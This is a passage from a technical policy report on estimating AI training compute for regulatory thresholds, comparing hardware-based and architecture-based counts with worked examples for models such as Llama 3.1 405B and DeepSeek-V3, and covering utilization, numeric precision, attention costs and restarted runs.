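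Model FLOP utilization avoids both problems. An engineer calculates how many operations the model needs for each token, multiplies by the number of tokens processed per second, and divides the result by the peak throughput of the chips. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a paper on the design of recommendation systems, describes such a measurement unusually clearly. The researchers let the training run for 30 steps to settle, then counted the operations in one step. They timed another 150 steps in three groups, including the time to load data, and let the slowest chip set the time for each step. For one baseline model they found 58.67 million operations per training example, 8,192 examples per chip in each step, and 107.5 milliseconds per step:

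58.67 × 10^6 × 8,192 ÷ 0.1075 = 4.47 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

This is 1.43% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Ranking models of this kind do little matrix arithmetic for their size, so the low value is normal for them, and a "typical" utilization does not suit every kind of model.

The researchers accepted a measurement only if the standard deviation of the three groups was at most 5% of their average. The average of three such values has a standard uncertainty of at most about 3%. But the 150 steps took only 16 seconds, and steady operation over so short a time is weak evidence about a two-month run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight language model from the company Reflection, gives a utilization of 21% for steady operation and 18% over all executed steps. Multiplying all the hours by the steady figure overstates the total by 17%. A developer can avoid this error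 by dividing the tokens processed in the whole run by the run's total chip-hours.

Model FLOP utilization has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Its definition, over a whole run, is

U = (operations per token × tokens) ÷ (N × L × H),

and if this U goes into the formula for C, then N, L and H cancel and only the operations per token times the tokens remain. The hardware-based count has turned into an architecture-based count. This is convenient for the uncertainty budget, because errors in the chip-hours and the peak no longer matter as long as the developer uses the same values in both places. It is bad for verification. The comparison of the two counts that Erben and colleagues propose checks nothing if the utilization in one count came from the arithmetic in the other. For a real check, U has to come from hardware counters.

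With whole-run logs, a standard uncertainty of about 3% for model FLOP utilization is defensible, but the uncertainty in operations per token is additional and can be larger. Zhao and colleagues give two utilizations for DeepSeek-V3, 43.73% and 38.94%, which differ by 12%. The higher value counts the full attention matrix, which compares every token with every other. The lower value counts only the half that a language model needs, because it never looks ahead to later tokens. When the same team trained the model on two different network layouts, the utilization changed only from 43.73% to 43.68%, which they attributed to normal fluctuation. The measurement was therefore repeatable to about a tenth of a percent, roughly a hundredth of the difference caused by the choice of definition.

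### Recomputed activations

Hardware counters and model FLOP utilization also differ in how they count calculations that developers run twice. For each batch of training text, the model makes its predictions in the forward pass, and the computer works out how to adjust each parameter in the backward pass. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, which take a great deal of memory to store. Many developers therefore discard some activations and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them.

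The chips perform these operations, so the counters include them. Model FLOP utilization leaves them out because it covers only operations the model needs in principle. The Commission lets providers leave them out of the declared figure, as the Frontier Model Forum does.

Recomputing the forward pass can raise the number of operations the chips perform by as much as a third. According to Erben and colleagues, a forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and a backward pass about four. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds another two, so the chips perform eight operations where the model needs six. A reading of 48% from the hardware counters then corresponds to a model FLOP utilization of 36%. For partial recomputation, the developer divides the reading by 1 + r/3, where r is the share of the forward pass that it repeated. DeepSeek recomputed only some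 light steps and describes the extra computation as minor. If a developer knows only that it recomputed between half and all of the forward pass, the correction adds a standard uncertainty of about 4%.

Excluding recomputation is also reasonable under a ban, since a treaty body has no interest in limiting wasted work. But it makes the count harder to check. Recomputing activations looks the same in a chip's counters as doing a third more training, so a reviewer would have to see the training program's settings to believe the lower figure.

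### When nobody measured the utilization

Outsiders, and developers with poor records, have to assume a value. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which they take from a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and others. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. One of these is "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters that trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips:

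370,000 × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's result is 6.5 × 10^23. The Commission assumed the 50%, and the total changes in proportion to it. The other inputs come from a model card or a datasheet.

| Utilization | Origin of the value | Total for Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Beam, over all executed steps | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 20% | bottom of the usual range | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
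| 44% | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 50% | the Commission's assumption | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60% | top of the usual range | 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 95% | a "GPU busy" reading, entered by mistake | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |

The top of the usual utilization range gives a total three times as large as the bottom. Model H would still be legal under the strictest proposed ban, at 10^24 FLOP, for any utilization up to 76%, so the assumed utilization doesn't affect the result there. It matters more for Model B, another of the Commission's examples, which is an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The Commission puts Model B at about 10^23 FLOP, the level above which it generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as a general-purpose model. On the Commission's figures, Model B exceeds that level only if its utilization was above 46%.

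If every utilization from 20% to 60% is equally likely, the best estimate is 40%, with a standard uncertainty of 11.5 percentage points (29% of the estimate). Model H then comes to 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 7.8 × 10^23. The Commission's 30% margin would cover only three-fifths of the 20% to 60% range. Its choice of 50% is a quarter higher than the midpoint. Erring high is prudent for a regulator that wants to find large models, but unfair to a developer near a ban.

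Newer figures don't narrow the range. Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, DeepSeek-V3's figure is 44%, and Beam's 18% is below the range. An Epoch AI analysis of training trends found that utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), but it had estimates for only 22 models.

Beam's chips each ran about 9% faster than DeepSeek's, although they reached a lower percentage of their peak. Reflection measured against the 16-bit dense peak of Nvidia's B300, which is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 trillion FLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek's older H800s achieved 432 trillion, with a peak less than half as high. This is a good reason not to apply a percentage from one generation of chips to the next. A reviewer who applied DeepSeek's 44% to a run like Beam's would roughly double the total.

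### The wrong peak for DeepSeek-V3

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but each halving of the length lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues argue that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a similar result for 8-bit training. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss from 8-bit training was within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

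If all operations count equally, a hardware-based count has to use the peak for the format in which the chips worked. Erben and colleagues recommend exactly that, and it is correct as long as U refers to the same peak. DeepSeek-V3 is a case where it didn't. DeepSeek performed most of the model's matrix multiplications on 8-bit numbers, so a careful reviewer would look up the 8-bit peak of the H800, which is twice the 16-bit one. The reviewer would then find the utilization of 43.73% in the paper by Zhao and colleagues. But they measured it against the 16-bit peak. They state this, and their figures confirm it, since 432 trillion FLOP/s divided by 0.4373 gives 988 trillion. For the 2.664 million hours of pre-training, the four possible combinations are:

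| Peak throughput of one chip | With 43.73% | With 21.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 988 trillion FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP (correct) | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1,976 trillion FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP (correct) |

Mistakenly combining the 8-bit peak with the 43.73% utilization figure doubles the total. The correct figure for DeepSeek-V3 is less than half the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP, but the doubled figure would be close enough that the Commission's 30% margin would extend past the limit. The error is hard to notice because every input comes from a datasheet or the developer and the result looks plausible.

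Neither peak fits the whole run, because DeepSeek kept the attention calculations, the first and last layers and several smaller steps in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Suppose 90% of the operations used 8-bit numbers and 10% used 16-bit numbers. The chip takes half as long for an 8-bit operation as for a 16-bit one, so its ceiling is 988 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1), or about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s. For chips that run several jobs in different formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the shortest format, even though this may overstate the total. Under a ban, that overstatement could make a legal run look like a violation.

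The simplest way to avoid pairing a utilization figure with the wrong peak is to declare H × U as a single number, the throughput that each chip achieved. For DeepSeek's chips, that was 432 trillion FLOP/s. The developer can still give the peak and the percentage next to it, so that reviewers can see whether the speed is plausible.

### Whether a shorter number should count for less

The mismatch would also disappear if a treaty weighted each operation by the length of its numbers. US export controls rate chips this way, using a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 has a rating of about 15,800 on both 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) and 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8). A declared figure in 16-bit equivalents would count an 8-bit operation as half, so the choice between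 the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks would no longer affect the total. Weighted operations are also closer to what an inspector can observe, because the maximum for an hour on a given chip is the same in either format. The Frontier Model Forum, which favours equal counting, concedes that the underlying workload may differ with precision.

Weighting operations by precision has a serious drawback under a ban. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit equivalents, a developer may perform 2 × 10^24 operations by training on 8-bit numbers, or 4 × 10^24 if 4-bit numbers suffice. If 8-bit training reduces quality as little as DeepSeek's tests suggest, a developer who uses it gets almost twice the training for the same declared figure. A limit on total operations is meant to limit what a model can learn, and the evidence favours counting operations equally for numbers of 8 to 32 bits.

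For much shorter numbers the case is less clear, and Erben and colleagues contradict themselves. Their annex tells developers to count all operations equally regardless of precision. But the body of the study discusses BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit and so replaces multiplications with much simpler steps. There they propose that BitNet's training compute could be as low as 0.16ND instead of the usual 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. A run of 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula would then count as 2.6 × 10^23. That run would be at ten times the limit of the strictest proposed ban under the annex's rule, but at about a quarter of the limit under the BitNet formula.

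The figure of 0.16 comes from energy use. On the hardware Erben and colleagues consider, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together take 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the BitNet versions take 0.20. The ratio is about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16. But energy use is not a count of operations, and measuring compute by energy would also discount 8-bit operations, which the annex rules out. Erben and colleagues also describe the result as an estimate of BitNet's compute for inference, the use of a finished model, while the 6 in the usual formula covers training. Their advice that developers count the operations the chips actually perform is sound, but it doesn't lead to 0.16. If single-bit parameters eliminate the multiplications and leave the additions, a count that weights both equally falls by half, to 3ND.

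Until a treaty body chooses a rule, a developer can list its operations by number format so a reviewer can apply either rule to the same records. For DeepSeek-V3, equal counting gives 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. In 16-bit equivalents, the total would be at least half that, 2.1 × 10^24, even if every operation had used 8-bit numbers. Both totals are above a ban at 10^24 and below the EU's limit of 10^25, so the choice of rule wouldn't change the outcome in this case.

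## Counting from the model's arithmetic, and how far the two counts agree

A developer can avoid most questions about chips by counting the operations that the model's design requires. For language models, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters here, not the number of chips, and D is the number of tokens that the model processed in training. The European Commission applies the formula to "Model A", which has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

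6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. Another of the Commission's examples, Model G, went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of the dataset instead would declare less than 1% of the compute.

### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters sit in layers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are the parameters. A layer with 3 inputs and 2 outputs has 6 weights. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. This takes two operations per parameter, or 12 for this layer.

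In the backward pass, the computer works out how a small change in each parameter of a layer would change the loss, which it needs to adjust that parameter. It also works out how a small change in each of the layer's inputs would change the loss, which it needs to do the same for the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) explains that each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, and the two passes together take six. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing, because developers do it once for a large batch of tokens, which was 16 million tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

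Inconsistent conventions can make the count wrong. Chips perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, which chipmakers count as two operations. Some profilers, programs that measure what other software does, count it as one, so a developer who relies on such a profiler will declare half the true total. Epoch AI's guide is also inconsistent. Its main text multiplies the forward pass by 3, while an appendix on recurrent networks, an older design, multiplies it by 3.5. The 3.5 looks like a remnant of an earlier draft and would raise the result by 17%.

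### Long texts

Attention, the step that relates the tokens of a text to one another, doesn't fit the formula because it takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. In each layer, the computer compares a token with every earlier token and then adds up information from them. Each of these two steps takes two operations for every value that represents a token. The number of those values is the model's width, so the two steps together take 4 × width operations for each earlier token. On average, half of the text comes before a given token, so one layer needs 2 × width × length operations per token in the forward pass and 6 × width × length including the backward pass.

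In the standard design, a layer has about 12 × width² parameters, for which the simple formula counts 72 × width² operations per token. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the share that attention adds to the simple count:

length ÷ (12 × width).

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the simple count for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,072 tokens. Attention adds far more for a small model. At a width of 2,048, which is typical for about a billion parameters, attention on texts of 131,072 tokens takes more than five times as much computation as everything else, so the simple formula covers less than a sixth of the total. Some designs compare each token with only a few others, and their developers have to count the comparisons the chips actually make.

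The Commission tries to restrict the simple formula to models for which attention is negligible. Its annex allows the formula if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, but any realistic language model passes this test. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a million tokens. The factor of one-twelfth suggests that the Commission meant the model's width rather than its number of parameters, as in the ratio above. Under a ban, this mistake would let a developer follow the official method and still declare only a fraction of its compute.

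### Parameters that do more or less work

In a mixture-of-experts model, developers divide many of the parameters into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N should then include only the parameters that a token uses, called the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, according to its technical report. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's limit, while all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, about six times the limit. The Commission defines N as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter.

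Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, meaning they stop adjusting those parameters while they train the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations for a frozen parameter instead of six, because the computer doesn't have to calculate how to adjust it but still has to pass information back to earlier layers. If all the earlier layers are frozen too, the computer can skip that step as well, so frozen parameters at the start of a model need only two operations each. Erben and colleagues' formula doesn't include this case.

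Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and freezes 90 billion of the parameters. The simple formula gives 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting four operations per frozen parameter per token gives 1.26 × 10^23, and counting two gives 7.2 × 10^22. Only the last total is below the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training, so a reviewer would need to know which layers the developer froze.

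Models for images can use the same parameters many times. In a convolutional layer, the computer slides small filters across the image and repeats the same calculation at each position. Epoch AI's guide gives the example of 16 filters with 125 parameters each, or 2,000 in all, and an image that offers 40,000 positions. The forward pass takes

2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10^8 operations per image,

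not the 4,000 that two operations per parameter would suggest. The guide states the right formula, but its worked example puts the size of the image where the size of the filter should be. The result is 1.0 × 10^12, which is 6,400 times too high. The database documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, has the same mistaken formula in its table of layers. A comparison with the chip-hours of a real run would expose an error of that size immediately. For models that cut images into patches and process them like words, the simple formula is still usable as long as D includes the patches.

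### Which shortcuts fit the 5% allowance

The Frontier Model Forum's examples for its 5% allowance are small steps that most engineers ignore, such as adding a constant to each output, rescaling the values between layers, adding a layer's input to its output, and running the small network that chooses the experts.

The Forum's list also includes the embedding, a table that holds the values for each token. Looking up a value takes no arithmetic, so a developer who includes the table in N overstates the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, the table has 128,000 rows of 16,384 values, about 0.5% of the parameters. The share is much larger in Epoch AI's worked example, the first transformer, a 2017 design on which today's language models are based. Embeddings make up 62 million of its 210 million parameters. Counting two operations for every parameter gives 4.2 × 10^8 per token in the forward pass, more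 than a third above the 3.1 × 10^8 from counting layer by layer.

The Forum's examples don't include attention. Leaving it out would have been acceptable for Llama 3.1 405B if Meta had trained only on texts of 8,192 tokens, but about 5% of the training used texts of about 131,000 tokens, which pushes the omission past 5%. The Forum's rule also has a more general weakness under a ban, because a developer has to estimate each omission to prove that they add up to less than 5%, and can then simply add those estimates to the total. The allowance saves much work only for developers far enough from the limit to tolerate a much larger error.

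### Llama 3.1 405B counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published more about it than most companies do about their largest models. Erben and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula, which implies 15.6 trillion tokens, and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count. The simple estimate is about 6% lower, and they conclude that the simple formula is good enough in most cases.

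The ratio for attention reproduces their detailed figure almost exactly. If 95% of the tokens were in texts of 8,192 tokens and 5% in texts of 131,072, attention adds 7.3% to the simple count, for a total of about 4.08 × 10^25. This suggests that they counted only comparisons with earlier tokens. Counting the full attention matrix, as DeepSeek did for the higher of its two utilization figures, would double the addition to 14.6% and give 4.35 × 10^25. NVIDIA seems to count the full matrix. Its instructions for measuring performance give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one 8,192-token sequence of Llama 3.1 405B. That is 9% more than the simple formula gives, while counting half the matrix would add only 4%.

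For the hardware-based count, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page that reproduces Meta's model card for the whole family, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. At the chip's 16-bit peak, those hours allow

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

Within the range of 38% to 43% that Meta reported for utilization, its main configuration of 16,384 chips reached 41%.

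| Method | Total for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| With attention to earlier tokens only | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP |
| With the full attention matrix | 4.35 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 38% utilization | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilization | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 43% utilization | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

At 41% utilization, the hardware-based count is 11% higher than the detailed one. The most likely reason is that the model card's hours cover more than steady training, since it describes them only as the total time required to train each model. Hardware failures probably explain only a small part of the gap. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered utilization in Llama 3's training by only about 1%. The two counts would match if utilization over all the hours were 37%.

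The gap doesn't matter for Llama 3.1 405B, because every estimate in the table is about four times the EU's limit. For a run with the same proportions but 41 times smaller, the simple formula would give 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the detailed count 9.9 × 10^23 and the chip-hours 1.10 × 10^24. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the run would be legal by the first two counts and a violation by the third.

### How well the counts agree across many models

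The average factor of 1.4 between the two counts (standard deviation 0.68) comes from 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. Erben and colleagues also report an R² of 0.897 for the comparison. R² measures how closely points follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit. It is a weak measure of accuracy, because it would be 1 even if one count were always exactly twice the other.

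They don't say which count they divided by which to get the factor of 1.4. If they always divided the larger by the smaller, no ratio could be below 1, and such a large standard deviation would mean that most pairs agreed well while a few were far apart. If they always divided one method's count by the other's, one method tends to give higher totals, and a reviewer should expect that difference in honest declarations too.

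The earlier evidence comes from Epoch AI's 2022 guide by Jaime Sevilla and his co-authors. For the few models where they could apply both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. A footnote rounds this to 2, the figure that Erben and colleagues quote.

Outsiders made both comparisons from whatever developers had published, which was often very little. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that none of the award-winning papers at three AI conferences in 2021 stated its training compute unambiguously. If a paper doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from similar models, typically at 30% to 50%, and that range alone can change the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7. The 2022 guide also recommends guessing the number format from the year and the size of the company, and using an average chip for the year if the paper doesn't name one.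 The database's highest confidence label, "Confident", means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way.

A developer's training program records how many tokens the model processed, and its engineers can work out the operations per token from the model's configuration. Once a treaty body has decided how to count attention, a standard uncertainty of 1% or 2% is realistic for the architecture-based count. The uncertainty of a hardware-based count from good logs might reach 5%, mostly because hardware counters need corrections. Honest counts of the same work would then differ by less than about 11% in 95% of cases, and a difference of a factor of 1.4 would be strong evidence that one of them is missing something. These percentages are judgements, since no developer appears to have published such a comparison from its own logs.

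Profilers could make the architecture-based count easier, but experts disagree about how far to trust them. Epoch AI found in 2022 that profilers worked for the forward pass, but most gave wrong results when the backward pass was included. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu asked the makers of training software to build in a reliable counter. Erben and colleagues recommended profilers in 2025 without repeating the warning. A cautious developer can profile only the forward pass and multiply the count by three, after checking whether the tool counts a multiplication with an addition as one operation or two.

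### When the second count is not a check

Because engineers calculate model FLOP utilization from the model's arithmetic, a hardware-based count that uses it can't expose a false number of tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, which takes 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula, but declares only 1.5 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The run used 758,000 H100 chip-hours at a true utilization of 40%. If the developer calculates utilization from the declared tokens, it gets 33%, which is an ordinary value. Multiplying that by the chip-hours and the chip's peak speed gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP again. The two counts therefore match exactly, even though the run is over the limit of the strictest proposed ban.

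A utilization measured during steady training, like Meta's 41%, is slightly better. Multiplying it by all the chip-hours tests whether the chips could have processed the declared tokens in the declared time. In the example, the chip-hours would be 20% too high for the declared tokens, and the developer would have to explain why. But if both counts use the same number of operations per token, a mistake in that number affects them equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation would halve both totals.

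DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours give 4.14 × 10^24 FLOP if utilization counts the full attention matrix and 3.69 × 10^24 if it counts half. The difference is the compute for the other half, so subtracting it from the lower total removes attention altogether and leaves 3.24 × 10^24, less than 2% below the simple formula's 3.29 × 10^24. This agreement mainly shows that DeepSeek's engineers used the standard formula to calculate utilization and that their tokens, speed and hours are consistent, though a reviewer might take it for an excellent match between chips and arithmetic.

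Utilization measured by hardware counters doesn't depend on the model's size or token count. In the example with the undeclared tokens, accurate counters would show 40%, and the hardware-based count would be 1.08 × 10^24, 20% above the declaration. Engineers can correct the readings for partly loaded matrix units by running plain matrix multiplications of a known size on the same chips. Calibrating the counters on the model itself would make the hardware-based count depend on the model's arithmetic again.

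Erben and colleagues also suggest a third estimate, from chip-hours that a regulator infers from energy use. The published figures for Llama 3.1 can't be used for this, because Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the chip-hours. The model card lists the chip's peak power of 700 watts for every model in the family, and the emissions come to about 0.29 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per chip-hour for all three sizes. Readings from the data centre's electricity meters would be independent evidence of how long the chips ran, but a reviewer would still need the counters to know how much computation the chips did.

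## Failed, restarted and discarded runs

Hardware counters record every operation a chip performs, including work that never reached the finished model. Large runs produce a lot of this work because chips fail, training sometimes goes wrong, and developers try things that don't succeed. To limit the work lost to a fault, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state. After a fault, they usually resume from the latest checkpoint, according to *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of recovery methods.

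Developers lose chip time in four ways. Chips sit idle after a fault until the run restarts. They then repeat the steps computed since the last checkpoint. If the loss suddenly rises and doesn't recover (divergence), the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different settings. Developers also abandon whole experiments and branches (alternative versions of a run that continue from a shared checkpoint).

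| Event | Hardware-based count | Architecture-based count | Position of the rule-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips idle after a fault | no operations, but inflates the total if utilization covers only steady training | leaves it out | nobody would count it |
| Steps repeated after a fault | includes them | depends on how the developer counts tokens | Casper and colleagues would count them; the others have no specific rule |
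| Run rewound after divergence | includes the lost stretch | depends on how the developer counts tokens | Casper and colleagues would count it; the others are unclear or would probably leave it out |
| Abandoned branch or experiment | includes it if its chip-hours are in the records | leaves it out unless the developer adds it | Casper and colleagues would count it; the others mostly leave it out |

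### What an interruption costs

If a developer saves a checkpoint every T minutes and a restart takes R minutes, the expected loss per interruption is

T ÷ 2 + R.

A fault can occur at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. Of the time lost to the fault, only that half-interval contains training operations, because the chips are idle during the restart.

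The best public record of interrupted training is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for example for software updates, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs were the largest category, with 148 cases (35% of unexpected interruptions, although Meta's table gives 30.1%). Automatic systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. Meta put its effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, at more than 90%.

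Meta did not give T or R, but Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates both. Saving more often costs time at every checkpoint, and saving less often costs more work at every fault. Epoch AI's formula for the best interval is

T = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between faults).

With 2.5 seconds per checkpoint and a fault every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 4 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that a restart takes about 5 minutes, so each interruption takes up about 7 minutes, including the repeated work. Over 419 interruptions this comes to 49 hours, or 3.8% of the 54 days. The chips spent only 14 of those hours repeating work. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta reports for its main configuration, the repeated work comes to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about 1% of the period's computation, but a third of the threshold in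 the strictest proposed ban.

Epoch AI concludes that saving checkpoints and repeating work took 2.1% of the time and lowered utilization by about 1%. The 1% is probably a percentage point, because 2.1% of 41% utilization is about 0.9 points. The relative loss would then be 2.1%, or about 4.8% with restarts included.

Other estimates differ, mainly because they assume different checkpoint intervals. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that Llama 3 wasted over 300,000 chip-hours even with the best interval, or about 1% of the hours on Meta's model card. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), developers typically save only every 30 minutes, and a fault every three hours then lowers utilization by 19%. If that is a share of the running time, each fault wastes 34 minutes, 15 on repeated work and 19 on everything else. Llama 3's loss must have been smaller, because Meta reports more than 90% effective training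 time.

The hardware-based count for Llama 3.1 405B was 11% higher than the other count, and lost time could still explain most of that gap. If effective training time was just above 90% of total hours and Meta measured its 41% utilization during steady training, multiplying that utilization by all the hours would overstate the compute by up to 11%.

### Clusters of 100,000 chips

On larger clusters, faults are more frequent and restarts take longer. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips achieved 95% to 97% effective training time. For 100,000 chips, they expect a fault every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

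The 44% is a calculation and may be too pessimistic. The job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight chips per server, the same rate on 100,000 chips would mean a fault about every 50 minutes and an effective time of 80%. For effective time to fall to 44%, servers in the larger cluster would have to fail almost three times as often.

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of the waiting by dividing the cluster into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the others continue. In a single test on 98,000 chips, they shut down one group and later brought it back, which stalled the whole cluster for about three minutes. With a fault every 18 minutes, they calculate an effective training time of 80%. The surviving groups repeat at most the interrupted step, which takes about 20 seconds, so repeated work is about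 2% of the training.

Idle time can therefore distort a hardware-based count far more than repeated steps can, but it does not affect an architecture-based count. The chips in the test each achieved about 450 trillion FLOP/s in steady training. A developer that multiplied this speed by all hours, including idle ones, would overstate the total by 25% if effective time was 80%, and by a factor of 2.3 if it was 44%.

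A reviewer can't correct for time lost to failures by assuming a typical value. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company ByteDance achieved 97% effective time over three months on 9,600 chips. In *HLAT* (2024), which describes a language model trained on Amazon's chips, the system was running 78% of the time in a test without automatic recovery and 99% with it. The difference comes from software and staffing, which an outsider can't infer from the number of chips.

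### Repeated steps and the token count

Whether an architecture-based count includes repeated steps depends on how the developer counts tokens. A training program usually records its position in the data so that it can resume from there. Salpekar and colleagues require their system to train on each batch exactly once, and it saves this position at every step. A token count taken from the final position leaves out work lost to a fault, while a sum of every step in the program's log includes it. Either total could reasonably be reported as "tokens processed in training".

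Among rule-makers, only Casper and colleagues offer much help with failed, restarted and discarded runs. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission exempt recalculated activations, but that exemption doesn't cover repeated steps. A developer could easily misread the Forum's word for recalculated activations, "recomputations", as permission to leave repeated steps out.

When a fault forces a run to repeat steps, Erben and colleagues would probably leave out the lost copy of each step, since its updates never reached the final model. Casper and colleagues would count both copies.

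Leaving out repeated steps makes more sense under a ban on what a model may learn, because the model learned from each batch only once. Counting or excluding these steps changes the total by about 1% for a run like Llama 3 with frequent checkpoints. With checkpoints every 30 minutes, the difference would be about 8%, which is enough to decide whether a run near the threshold exceeds it.

### Two honest totals for a rewound run

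Divergence was common in early large runs. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model released in 2022, on 992 A100 chips over about two months. *OPT* (2022) records at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. When the loss diverged, Meta's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and continued. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey that draws on Meta's records of the run, reports that 56% of the total time went to dealing with failures. When training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, Meta saw few sudden rises in the loss and never had to intervene to correct a divergence.

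Hardware faults can also force a developer to rewind. Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, and engineers may notice only when the loss jumps. Of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for 32,000 chips, 37 (5.5%) were such faults or similar numerical errors, and tracing the cause took several hours to several days. By then the latest checkpoints may be corrupt too. One rule for both hardware faults and divergence is more practical, because separate rules would require a reviewer to establish why the loss rose.

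Suppose a developer is training a model of 100 billion parameters and the loss diverges after 1.2 trillion tokens. The developer returns to a checkpoint at 0.9 trillion, lowers the learning rate and finishes at 1.5 trillion. The finished model's training path contains 1.5 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the simple formula, but the chips processed 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would permit the first total but not the second.

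Both totals are defensible. One developer could treat the lost 300 billion tokens as a discarded version under the Forum's rules, or leave them out because none of their updates survive in the final model, as Erben and colleagues' test implies. Another could count them under the Commission's instruction to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model, since those steps updated it at the time.

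The Commission exempts compute that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans". This seems to cover the compute lost when a run diverges, if an engineer studies the divergence and chooses a lower learning rate. But if software detects the divergence and lowers the rate automatically, no human has learned a lesson, so the same lost compute might count.

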